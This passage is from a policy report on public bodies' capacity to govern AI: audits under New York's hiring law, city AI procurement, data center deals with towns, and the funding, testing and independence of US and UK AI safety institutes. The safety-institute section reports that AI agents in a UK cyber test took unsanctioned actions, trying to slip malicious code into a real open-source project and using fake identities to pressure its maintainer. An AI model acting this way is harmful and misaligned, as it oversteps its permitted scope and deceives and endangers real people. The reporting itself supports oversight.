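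Most of the faults in the audits did not break the law. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer or vendor also usually chooses and pays the auditor. A department with plenty of statisticians could have caught the missing dates and impossible ratios, but it would still have had to accept many uninformative audits as legal.

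Extra staff would have helped even less with employers that published nothing. The commissioner can subpoena records showing how an employer used its software, but the department had no list of employers that used such software. An employer that received a subpoena could also have avoided the law's requirements by showing that its software counted for no more than the interview did.

The legal definition therefore probably explains more of the missing audits than the staff shortage does, though nobody can quantify either effect. The department overlooked problems in the audits it did review partly because it was short of expertise and partly because it failed to use the procedures and colleagues it already had.

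The two causes are also connected, because the department wrote the narrow definition itself when it had no AI experts of its own and no extra money for the law. It could propose a wider definition without waiting for the Council, as long as it gave some meaning to the word "substantially." Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. That would save inspectors the hundreds of hours the researchers spent searching. It would reveal employers that wrongly think they are exempt only if those employers also had to file a short explanation of why they think so.

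### What a city can demand as a buyer

Cities also buy AI systems, and a buyer doesn't need a legal definition to ask questions. For example, a city can ask what data a vendor used to train its system, how accurate the system is, and whether the vendor will train future versions on the city's records. The city can require answers before it buys, write the vendor's promises into the contract, and choose another vendor if the first one refuses.

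Checking a vendor's answers is harder. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent public records requests to 42 American agencies about their algorithms. The agencies consistently lacked basic facts, such as what data the vendor had used for training. Sometimes the vendor doesn't know either, because many vendors build their products on a larger developer's model, and the developer may not tell them what went into it. A contract with the vendor does not bind that developer, so a stricter clause may only get the vendor to admit that it doesn't know.

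A city can more easily check how a system behaves. The news outlet The Markup caught New York's own chatbot telling businesses to break the law, in reporting cited by the research institute Data & Society (2026). In January 2026, The Markup reported that Mamdani planned to shut the chatbot down. A city has the knowledge of local law and the patience needed to find mistakes like these, and it doesn't need access to the model's code.

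A city has to know which AI systems it has before it can test them. In 2023 the State Comptroller criticized New York's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI, after examining agencies that included the police and the education department. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), a follow-up review found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun assessing risks. But it had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Risk assessments were voluntary, and the central technology office relied on agencies to report their own tools.

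The city replied that its latest annual report on algorithms listed a record number of tools. That report uses a broader test than the one for private employers. A tool that merely assists in making decisions can count, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2026). But the record number shows only that agencies reported more tools than before, not how many they left out.

The Council has also required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess these tools and handle complaints. Later that summer, City Hall said the budget included six positions for the office, but it had announced nothing further about the office's work. Six people could review the riskiest systems, but only if agencies report them.

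### Pooling the work through the GovAI Coalition

Small cities can't afford even six people for this, so some have tried sharing the work. In the GovAI Coalition, which began in San José in 2023, American state and local governments write shared tools for buying AI, including contract terms. Kuehnert and colleagues report that it has more than 600 public bodies as members. Its best-known product is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors about how a system works, what data went into it and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used the form.

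The coalition and some of its members require the form from companies that want to join or sell, but many of the vendors' answers reveal little. Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 completed forms and scored them from one to three on how much they disclosed. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor said only that it had used "tens of thousands of images." Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a way to measure performance. Others gave figures that nobody outside the company could check, such as 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing." Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 getting the top score.

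Interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies help explain this. Several vendors saw the form as a way to advertise, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. They also worried that competitors would read anything they revealed, and that public records laws would expose even answers they gave a city privately. The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete and leaves each government to judge the answers. Some buyers did not want technical detail. "I don't care about the programming," said one city finance specialist, who wanted to know how the product would solve the problem.

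The form still helps buyers who follow up on vendors' answers. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process." That doesn't prove the process works, but a buyer can then ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the software. Small governments may not have anyone with time to ask, which limits how far a shared questionnaire can make up for missing staff.

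Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked with the coalition's leaders on the study, advise the coalition not to certify products based on these forms alone. They suggest adding trial runs, independent audits and a way for governments to tell one another how their purchases turned out. Sharing test results would probably save more work than sharing questions. One city could test a permit-reading tool on its own files and spare hundreds of others much of the effort, if its vendor contract allowed it to share the results.

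## What happens when a town negotiates with a data center developer?

When a town negotiates with a data center developer, the developer usually has more options because it can build in another town. By contrast, a city buying software can choose another vendor if it dislikes the answers it gets. Local governments decide whether to rezone land and give up taxes for data centers that can cost billions of dollars. A small town may have two or three planners and a part-time lawyer.

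### The stages of a deal

Data center developers usually begin with options on land, which give them the right to buy it later at an agreed price. The town has nothing to approve at this stage and may not know about the project. The Texas Tribune reported that officials from Crusoe, which is building a large data center in Abilene, Texas, said local outreach typically starts only once the company has its land and is choosing contractors and arranging finance.

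The developer then asks the town to rezone the land. Planning staff have to judge how much noise and traffic the data center will create and how much water it will use, often under a zoning code that never mentions data centers. If the code allows data centers "by right," staff can only check the plans against the code's written standards, and the council doesn't vote. Many towns are rewriting their codes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* covers 42 local measures on data centers, 33 of them from 2026.

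Many developers also ask for a tax abatement, which exempts some of the property's new value from tax for a number of years. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, agreed to a similar arrangement, a rebate of 70 percent of a data center's property tax for 20 years. The full tax could reach $1 billion, and the city expects to give back about $529 million. In return, the company will pay $18 million into a community fund.

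The Federation suggests that a town should receive at least as much as the abatement saves the developer. By that test, Cedar Rapids is more than $500 million short. But the test assumes that the company would have built there without the rebate. If it would otherwise have built elsewhere, the city gains up to $489 million, minus the cost of serving the site. Only the company knows which is true, just as only the monopoly knows its costs in Baron and Myerson's model.

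Agreements on power and water usually involve a utility as well as the town. Staff have to judge whether the cooling system will use as little water as the developer promises, and whether other customers will pay for new power lines. Water utilities complained to the Federation that individual data centers have no standard way of reporting their water use, so nobody can compare it with what the developer promised.

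The building permit comes last, when staff check detailed plans against construction and fire codes. By then the town has little left to withhold. One local official advised approving a data center and the plan for dismantling it together. Several of the Federation's interviewees knew of no data center that had ever closed, so such plans remain untested.

### Secrecy, timing and the developer's own figures

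Many officials agree to secrecy before they learn what a developer wants to build. Eric Bonds, a sociologist, and Viktor Newby, a student, sent records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data center. They found at least one nondisclosure agreement with a data center company in 25 of 31 localities, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

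Counts from other states are less complete. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that elected officials in Louisiana have signed at least 54 NDAs since early 2024, though some concern other kinds of projects. In *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, Huangpu (2026) counted at least eight data center NDAs in Pennsylvania. Tom's Hardware's *Wisconsin towns reportedly signed secret NDAs for billion-dollar data center deals* names four municipalities that reportedly signed them.

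Talen Energy told the supervisors of Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, that it would meet them only if they signed a nondisclosure agreement. One supervisor, Craig High, refused and never met the company. He found out months later that it was planning a data center. High thinks developers use secrecy so that a project is too far along to stop by the time residents hear about it.

An NDA can keep officials quiet even when it may not be enforceable. A commissioner in Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, signed one after the county's lawyer advised that the state's open records law made it unenforceable. Huangpu reports that the commissioner still did not reveal that Amazon would use the site until after the announcement.

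Developers can also hide their identity behind shell companies. KRGV's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026) describes Texas tax deals in which they often did so. FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reports that Culpeper County, Virginia, signed an NDA with an entity identified only as "The Company." A planner who doesn't know who the developer is can't call other towns to ask how noisy its data centers are or whether it kept its promises.

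Companies have ordinary business reasons for secrecy. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, says that land prices can change once competitors learn about a site. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the data center developer Applied Digital, says that plans for a new campus count as inside information at a listed company like his. An NDA keeps officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. Both are good reasons to hide a buyer's name for a while, but weaker reasons to hide how much water a site will use. The Western Virginia Water Authority blacked out that figure in contracts that a local news outlet had requested, according to WVTF (2026).

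Developers also supply much of the evidence about a project's benefits. Eneus Energy projected about 1,000 jobs and more than $9 billion in economic impact from a site near Harlingen, Texas. The figures came from a consulting firm's study, and Eneus said they "are not guarantees," according to The Texas Tribune. A town would need its own economist to challenge such a study, but not to ask for a written promise.

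Many towns have asked for little. *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers* (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026) found 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centers. The agreements guaranteed a total of 465 jobs, or more than $2 million in lost tax per guaranteed job, although the sites may employ more people than required. About half the agreements had no job terms at all. A lack of expertise doesn't easily explain this. Officials may have cared more about the tax they would still collect, or feared that the developer would go elsewhere.

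That fear can be reasonable. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026) describes developers in Georgia who filed the same proposal in several municipalities at once to find the fastest approval or the most generous incentives. NDAs make this easier because the developer knows every town's offer, while each town may know only its own.

### Two projects in Louisiana

Applied Digital is building a $3.6 billion data center on 300 acres near Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people in Rapides Parish. Its first phase will draw 300 megawatts, enough for roughly 200,000 homes on a summer day. State officials began signing nondisclosure agreements in December 2024. A state-created local board negotiated the deal, and all its members signed agreements too. The board approved the project on April 23, 2026, at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May.

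Residents could question the company at a town hall in June. Officials and company representatives said an outside study had found that the environmental impact would be negligible, but said they would not release it. The board's director said Applied Digital had required the NDAs and that economic development depends on them.

In nearby West Feliciana Parish, where a company is building a larger, $10 billion data center, parish president Kenny Havard chose not to use nondisclosure agreements. The parish posted its water and power agreements, land appraisals and the signed deal on its website. According to Michigan Public, residents still worry about water, noise and tax incentives, but they can read the details of the incentives.

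Staffing doesn't seem to explain the difference. Havard decided that the public should see the terms, and posting documents a parish already has costs almost nothing. But not every company will accept this. Meta required everyone to sign its own NDA before joining the talks over its Hyperion data center, also in Louisiana, according to The Lens' *'A muzzle on elected officials'* (2026). Openness also doesn't prove that West Feliciana got a better price.

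### A township that refused

Saline Township, Michigan, has 2,277 residents. In 2025 its board refused to rezone farmland for a data center that will use more than a gigawatt of power, about a quarter of the local utility's current peak capacity. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued. They accused the township of exclusionary zoning, which in Michigan means completely banning a lawful land use despite a demonstrated need for it.

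The township settled within weeks through a consent judgment, which a court can enforce. It had to let the project go ahead, and in return it got $4 million for farmland preservation, $2 million for a community fund and $8 million for area fire services, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The $14 million total is about $6,100 per resident, but less than 1 percent of the $2 billion the developers later said they had spent on equipment orders. The board also won limits on how the company could use the land, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*.

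Saline Township had legal expertise, as its attorney, Fred Lucas, worked with an outside specialist in land-use litigation. According to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*, the township settled because a lawsuit would be expensive and a court might reverse its decision. Lucas had also warned that even a win would not prevent someone from eventually building a data center there. A richer township might have fought longer, but it would have faced the same limit on its authority to refuse.

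The township had more freedom over taxes. In July 2026 it approved a much smaller tax break than one of the companies had proposed (Michigan Public, 2026). A developer probably finds it harder to sue over a tax break than over a refusal to rezone.

Asking for information can also lead to a lawsuit. According to States Newsroom, officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a plan because it did not make clear where the data center would get its water, and the developer sued.

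### What better-prepared governments get

Frederick County, Maryland, negotiated one of the strongest agreements that the Federation of American Scientists collected. The developer will contribute more than $110 million to schools, parks, a fire engine and other projects, and the county can move money between them without the company's consent. Noise at the boundary may not exceed 55 decibels, which is about one-thirtieth of the sound energy of the 70 decibels that the zoning would have allowed. The site's maximum allocation of drinking water will fall from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000 once a developer-funded system for reusing wastewater is ready.

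In return for what it wanted from the developer, Frederick County promised not to change its zoning rules for the project during construction, and it could also offer treated wastewater for cooling. It had an ordinance that set requirements for roads and other public facilities, so it didn't have to negotiate those from scratch. The county is far larger than Saline Township, and its council had already decided where it would allow data centers.

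The Federation calls such contracts community benefits agreements, whatever their official title. Terms vary widely:

| Place | What the developer promised | Tax relief |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million for a community fund | About $529 million over 20 years |
| El Paso, Texas | $800 million of investment and 50 jobs | Up to $550 million from the city and county over all phases |
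| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years, plus $5 million for a fire station | No tax on equipment for five years, then 5 percent of the usual amount for ten years and 25 percent for another ten |
| St. Louis, Missouri | $30 per square foot, or almost $16 million | None |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million for a foundation and a clean energy fund | None in the agreement |

The wording matters as much as the amounts. Lancaster's agreement requires the developers to back their payments with a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay, and limits them to 20,000 gallons of water a day. But it sets no decibel limit and lets the city complain about noise only once every two years. In Pima County, Arizona, the agreement mentions payments but lets the developer alone decide whether to make them, a problem that a good contract lawyer would spot without knowing anything about data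 centers.

Data centers can bring in a lot of money even with tax breaks. *Data Centers in Virginia*, by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that they supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five places with relatively mature markets. A study projects that data centers in Texas will generate $5.1 billion a year in local tax revenue by 2028 (reported in Cobler 2026, *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue*).

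Some local governments have concluded that they no longer need to offer tax abatements. Gerber (2026) reports in *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* that tech companies once expected abatements but some Indiana officials now refuse them. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent of voters backed requiring the city to get their approval before offering a data center developer any tax incentive. If developers keep building in such places, that will be good evidence that many earlier abatements were unnecessary.

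### Tax breaks that towns don't control

Towns also lose money through tax breaks they never negotiated. Most states exempt data centers from sales tax on servers and other equipment, and local governments often lose their share of that tax. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks and criticizes such subsidies, found that 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

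Georgia estimates that its local governments stand to lose $1.1 billion in 2026 from tax exemptions that the state awards, AutoInformed reports. A town could not recover this money with better negotiators, because it has no authority over the exemptions.

State governments have also misjudged the cost of their tax exemptions for data centers. Georgia raised its estimate for fiscal year 2026 by 664 percent, from about $330 million to $2.5 billion. Virginia's exemption cost $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 16 times early projections, and the cost of Texas's passed $1 billion after the state had predicted $130 million, according to Bloomberg Government. States have budget offices and economists, but the industry grew much faster than they expected. These figures can overstate the loss, since some of the data centers might not have come without the exemption.

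### Giving towns more help

A town can require an applicant to pay for expert review by depositing money that the town uses to hire engineers and lawyers of its choice. A $500,000 deposit would be trivial for a developer spending $3 billion, but it would buy far more analysis than most small towns could afford. Lancaster's agreement includes $250,000 for planning. But a deposit that covers only the review of an application won't pay for advice on whether to sign an NDA before anyone applies, or for defending a refusal in court.

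Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have proposed banning NDAs for large data centers. By late August 2026, only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Business groups have opposed the bills. Pennsylvania's governor banned NDAs on data center projects at the agencies he oversees, but the ban doesn't cover townships or counties. The state's House also voted 171 to 31 to deny a tax exemption to data centers that use NDAs, and the bill went to the Senate. Microsoft has promised to stop using NDAs with local governments.

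Local governments can also limit NDAs. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, bars its officials from signing them on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. In Pima County, all NDAs expire 90 days before a vote, and the county must then disclose every detail, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Pima's rule protects a company's plans during early talks and still gives residents three months to study them. The main argument for a state law is that a developer can avoid a local rule by going to another county.

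Towns have few organized ways to learn from one another. Even officials with years of data center experience told the Federation of American Scientists that they had learned about community benefits agreements only in the past six months. They mostly relied on informal calls to colleagues elsewhere. In Ohio, Cuyahoga County has published a guide with questions about power, water, backup generators and jobs, and advice for municipalities on negotiating, according to Axios' *Cuyahoga County's new data center playbook* (2026). At least 34 Texas counties have formally asked their state to make more information available.

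A town that needs more time can temporarily stop accepting projects. Fourteen of the 42 local measures the Federation studied were moratoriums, lasting from a few months to more than a year. One interviewee advised towns to use the time to study energy infrastructure first, because it also affects air quality and water supply.

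## What can national AI safety institutes do without the power to compel?

National AI safety institutes employ experts whom most towns lack, but they have less authority than a town council, which can refuse to rezone a field. Neither the British institute nor the American one can make a developer hand over a model, fix a flaw or postpone a launch. They need developers' consent to test unreleased models, and they depend on others to act on what they find.

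### Two budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has tested advanced models since November 2023. UK AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

Its American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

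The American center received $15 million for fiscal 2026. Congress provided $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The other $5 million came from a federal technology fund, which lent the center $10 million spread over two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the center's and its staff at more than three times. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the funding ratio at about eight to one because it leaves out the loan.

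The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the center's budget could fall by a third. The president asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for work such as rapid tests of new models and evaluations of Chinese ones. IFP notes that the administration prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models with much stronger hacking abilities than their predecessors.

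In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously backed a bill that would give the center $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to that effect. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the bill from exceeding the appropriations committee's $20 million ceiling. In November the Associated Press still reported the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

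### How IFP reached $84 million

IFP began with the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center, and estimated how many people each would take. It grouped the tasks into four kinds of work:

| Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing expertise on advanced AI into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Tracking AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million |
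| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |

These add up to $52 million, enough for roughly 150 people at the $350,000 or so that IFP budgeted for each technical employee. The $350,000 is the assumed salary multiplied by 1.8, roughly the ratio of operating costs to salaries at the center's parent institute. IFP then added managers and support staff, and 10 percent for other overheads. Outside contracts add another 10 percent, and computing brings the total to as much as $84 million.

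The estimate is close to the British institute's budget, but this isn't independent confirmation, because IFP based the estimate partly on that institute's staffing. IFP also assumed the same salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

A more doubtful assumption is that engineers can build a set of tests and move on to other work while the tests run for many years without major updates. The British institute had two simulated computer networks for testing hacking ability. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a version of Mythos Preview had broken through both by mid-May 2026. The networks can still measure weaker models, but the institute needs harder ones to tell the best models apart. If other tests go out of date this quickly, $84 million may be too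 low.

IFP estimates that a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million, close to the president's request. This version would run basic tests on new American and foreign models, but would have little time to work with industry or foreign partners.

The administration could find much of the money without Congress. The center's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70 percent of it. Raising the center's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of that discretionary money, though other laboratories would lose it.

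### How the British institute recruits

The British institute pays more than a normal civil service salary by adding a "technical allowance" to it. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers and engineers, gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. At the top level, a £70,395 allowance nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The institute sets this pay outside the government's framework for other digital specialists.

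It also has its own recruitment page and invites applications from people whose ideas don't fit any of its current teams. It can hire people of any nationality, but they must pass a criminal record check, and some posts require higher security clearance. Some staff come on secondment from other employers.

Even the British institute's top salary is less than a fifth of the average at OpenAI's British arm. It is also about the same as the salary IFP assumed for the American center, so the British institute probably has three times the staff because it has money for more posts, not because it pays more.

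The institute offers candidates other things that a developer may not, such as freedom from "product pressure" and direct influence on government. It also promises early access to several companies' models, whereas a researcher at OpenAI can't normally study an unreleased Anthropic model. Developers' cooperation therefore matters for recruitment as well as for testing.

Both institutes have hired senior people from developers. Jade Leung, a former head of governance at OpenAI, was the British institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister in mid-2026. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, heads AI safety at the American center. Transformer reports that many people consider the center's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

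Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that it was hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants talented people to come to the center for "tours of duty." That would bring in recent knowledge of how developers work, but the center would keep losing people as they became experienced.

### What the tests add

Developers usually publish a safety report, known as a system card, when they release an important model. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered, but none that the American center discovered.

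This is good evidence that outside testers find problems that developers miss, but it is a poor way to compare the two institutes, because a developer writes its own system card and decides which findings to mention. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI credited the American center on another occasion, saying their joint work had yielded insights about two new vulnerabilities.

The institutes can also run the same test on several companies' models. One of the British institute's simulated networks, "The Last Ones," has about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026, the two institutes used it to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and took over the network in one of ten attempts.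 The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

The network had no active defenders and included a deliberate way in, so these results don't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company. Still, neither Moonshot nor an American developer could easily have produced the comparison, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. The public can't do that, and developers have little reason to let a competitor do it.

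An institute's findings can easily be ignored, however. The American center appears to have tested Mythos only days before the Commerce Department blocked it with export controls in June. The center's director also reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials, business leaders and a former White House adviser.

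### Stretching a small staff

Smaller institutes can do useful work by sharing it. Singapore led a joint exercise that tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. According to UK AISI, France and Kenya wrote new tasks, while Australia, Japan and Korea checked the English data. France and Korea also varied the models' settings to see how much they affected the results. No single institute had to find speakers of all the languages, which included Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. But a government couldn't use the published results to choose between two products, because the results don't name the models.

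Japan AISI also writes guidance, which it can do without access to models. For example, it has explained why organizations that use AI should prepare for incidents and which executives and security teams should be involved.

AI can do some of the testing. In the Singapore exercise, two AI models graded the agents' behavior, and people in the participating countries reviewed the grades in their own languages. This saves people from grading everything from scratch, but they still have to check the models' grades.

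UK AISI has also released optstop, a program that ends a test once the results are precise or stable enough. It mainly saves on computing, which is a small part of the cost in IFP's estimate. Neither example shows how many staff hours an institute saved, so there is little basis yet for giving a testing body fewer staff because it has better tools.

### Testing by agreement

The American center's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of their models for national security risks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST said at the time that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Commerce Department later removed details of the three agreements from its website without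 explanation.

Even reporting accidents to the government is voluntary. In October the center and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take. It advises developers to notify the government.

The British institute, UK AISI, has a similar arrangement and says that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have agreed to work with it. Developers also benefit from free help from experts who may find a flaw before a criminal does, which is probably why voluntary testing worked for as long as it did.

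In September 2026, Anthropic showed how easily a developer can stop cooperating. It launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for approved partners only, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the British institute the model before launch, though it had given comparable American organizations access. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute until after launch.

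Anthropic did not explain why. British officials thought the company was falling into line with the Trump administration and feared that other American developers would do the same, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute already had the staff, money and computing power to test the model, so more resources would not have helped.

An institute outside the United States also depends on the US government for access to American models. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos. The EU lost it days later because of American export controls, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. A British law that compelled developers to share models could therefore require an American company to do something Washington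 had forbidden.

Institutes can test a model without anyone's permission once its developer has published the weights. The American center has assessed several open-weight Chinese models. But the models that most need checking before launch are often closed, and an institute sees only what their developers allow. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. If so, a developer's refusal to grant access will matter more over time.

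### The American center in 2026

The center has also had trouble with its own government. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer reports that he was removed partly because the administration dislikes Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In early November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

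The administration also limited what the center could publish. On June 2 Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was reining in the center over national security concerns. Republican senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its test findings, and asked it to let the center publish where possible, arguing that other researchers build on the results (Budd, 2026).

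The center has kept publishing, and several later accounts exaggerate in saying that it stopped. It released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on July 17 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23. In November it published draft guidance on measuring "uplift," or how much an AI model adds to what people could do without it, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments. But NIST lists no assessment focused on a new American model after June. The public can still learn about Chinese models from the center, but it learns about American ones mainly through comparisons.

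In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked people at the center to report to it informally.

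Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The center had little say over Mythos when it was further from the White House, and its officials might now tell decision-makers directly that a model is dangerous. But the public would find it harder to know whether officials had given such a warning or whether anyone had listened.

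The US government's new process for reviewing models before launch is private. White House officials discussed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others on August 4, with no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warn that the secrecy may give some companies a head start.

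The House bill would write the center into law, making it harder for a president to abolish. The bill leaves the question of greater authority to a study, so developers could still ignore the center's advice. It also would not reverse the June order on publication unless Congress added a duty to publish.

### Does dependence make an institute less candid?

An institute has reasons to avoid embarrassing developers. It needs access to their next models and may want to hire their staff. An employee on a two-year appointment may hope to return to a developer afterward. The British institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications, so its researchers sometimes work with people whose products the institute tests.

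The American center's mandate creates a further conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tasks it with both evaluating American models and protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A damaging report on an American model could help a foreign regulator argue for stricter rules.

The best evidence of candor comes from a British test that went wrong in late July 2026. The institute made 122 attempts with seven models on its simulated networks. In ten of these, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The agents came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Dunton's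 *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026).

The institute published this within about ten days, although it depends on both companies and the incident reflected badly on its own precautions. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Only the timing suggests that this was punishment, and British officials offered a different explanation. Even so, staff at an institute may now wonder whether they would lose access if they published something similar.

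OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support, which suggests that not every developer wants weak testers. But a company could sincerely value the center's help and also prefer a well-funded adviser to a regulator that can impose fines.

Outsiders can't compare the private feedback institutes give developers with what they later publish, so outsiders can't tell what the institutes left out. An institute could be frank about the flaws it publishes and still omit the worst ones, sometimes for the good reason that criminals could use them.

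In the American case, the government imposed the known restriction on publishing, and no developer is known to have asked for it. Burns lost his job partly because the White House disliked the company he had worked for, which is almost the opposite of what a theory of industry capture would predict. Agreeing with developers in advance on what an institute may publish would protect it from some commercial pressure, but not from the officials who appoint its director.

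## Can regulators with legal powers afford to use them?

Unlike the British and American testing institutes, a regulator with legal powers doesn't need a developer's consent. It can order a company to hand over documents and fine it for refusing. But the regulator's staff must then read the documents, and its lawyers must defend the fine in court. The European Union's AI Office has some of the world's strongest powers over AI developers, but a small staff to use them. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which formally makes the decisions.

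### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that grow stronger in stages. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. Article 93 lets it order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

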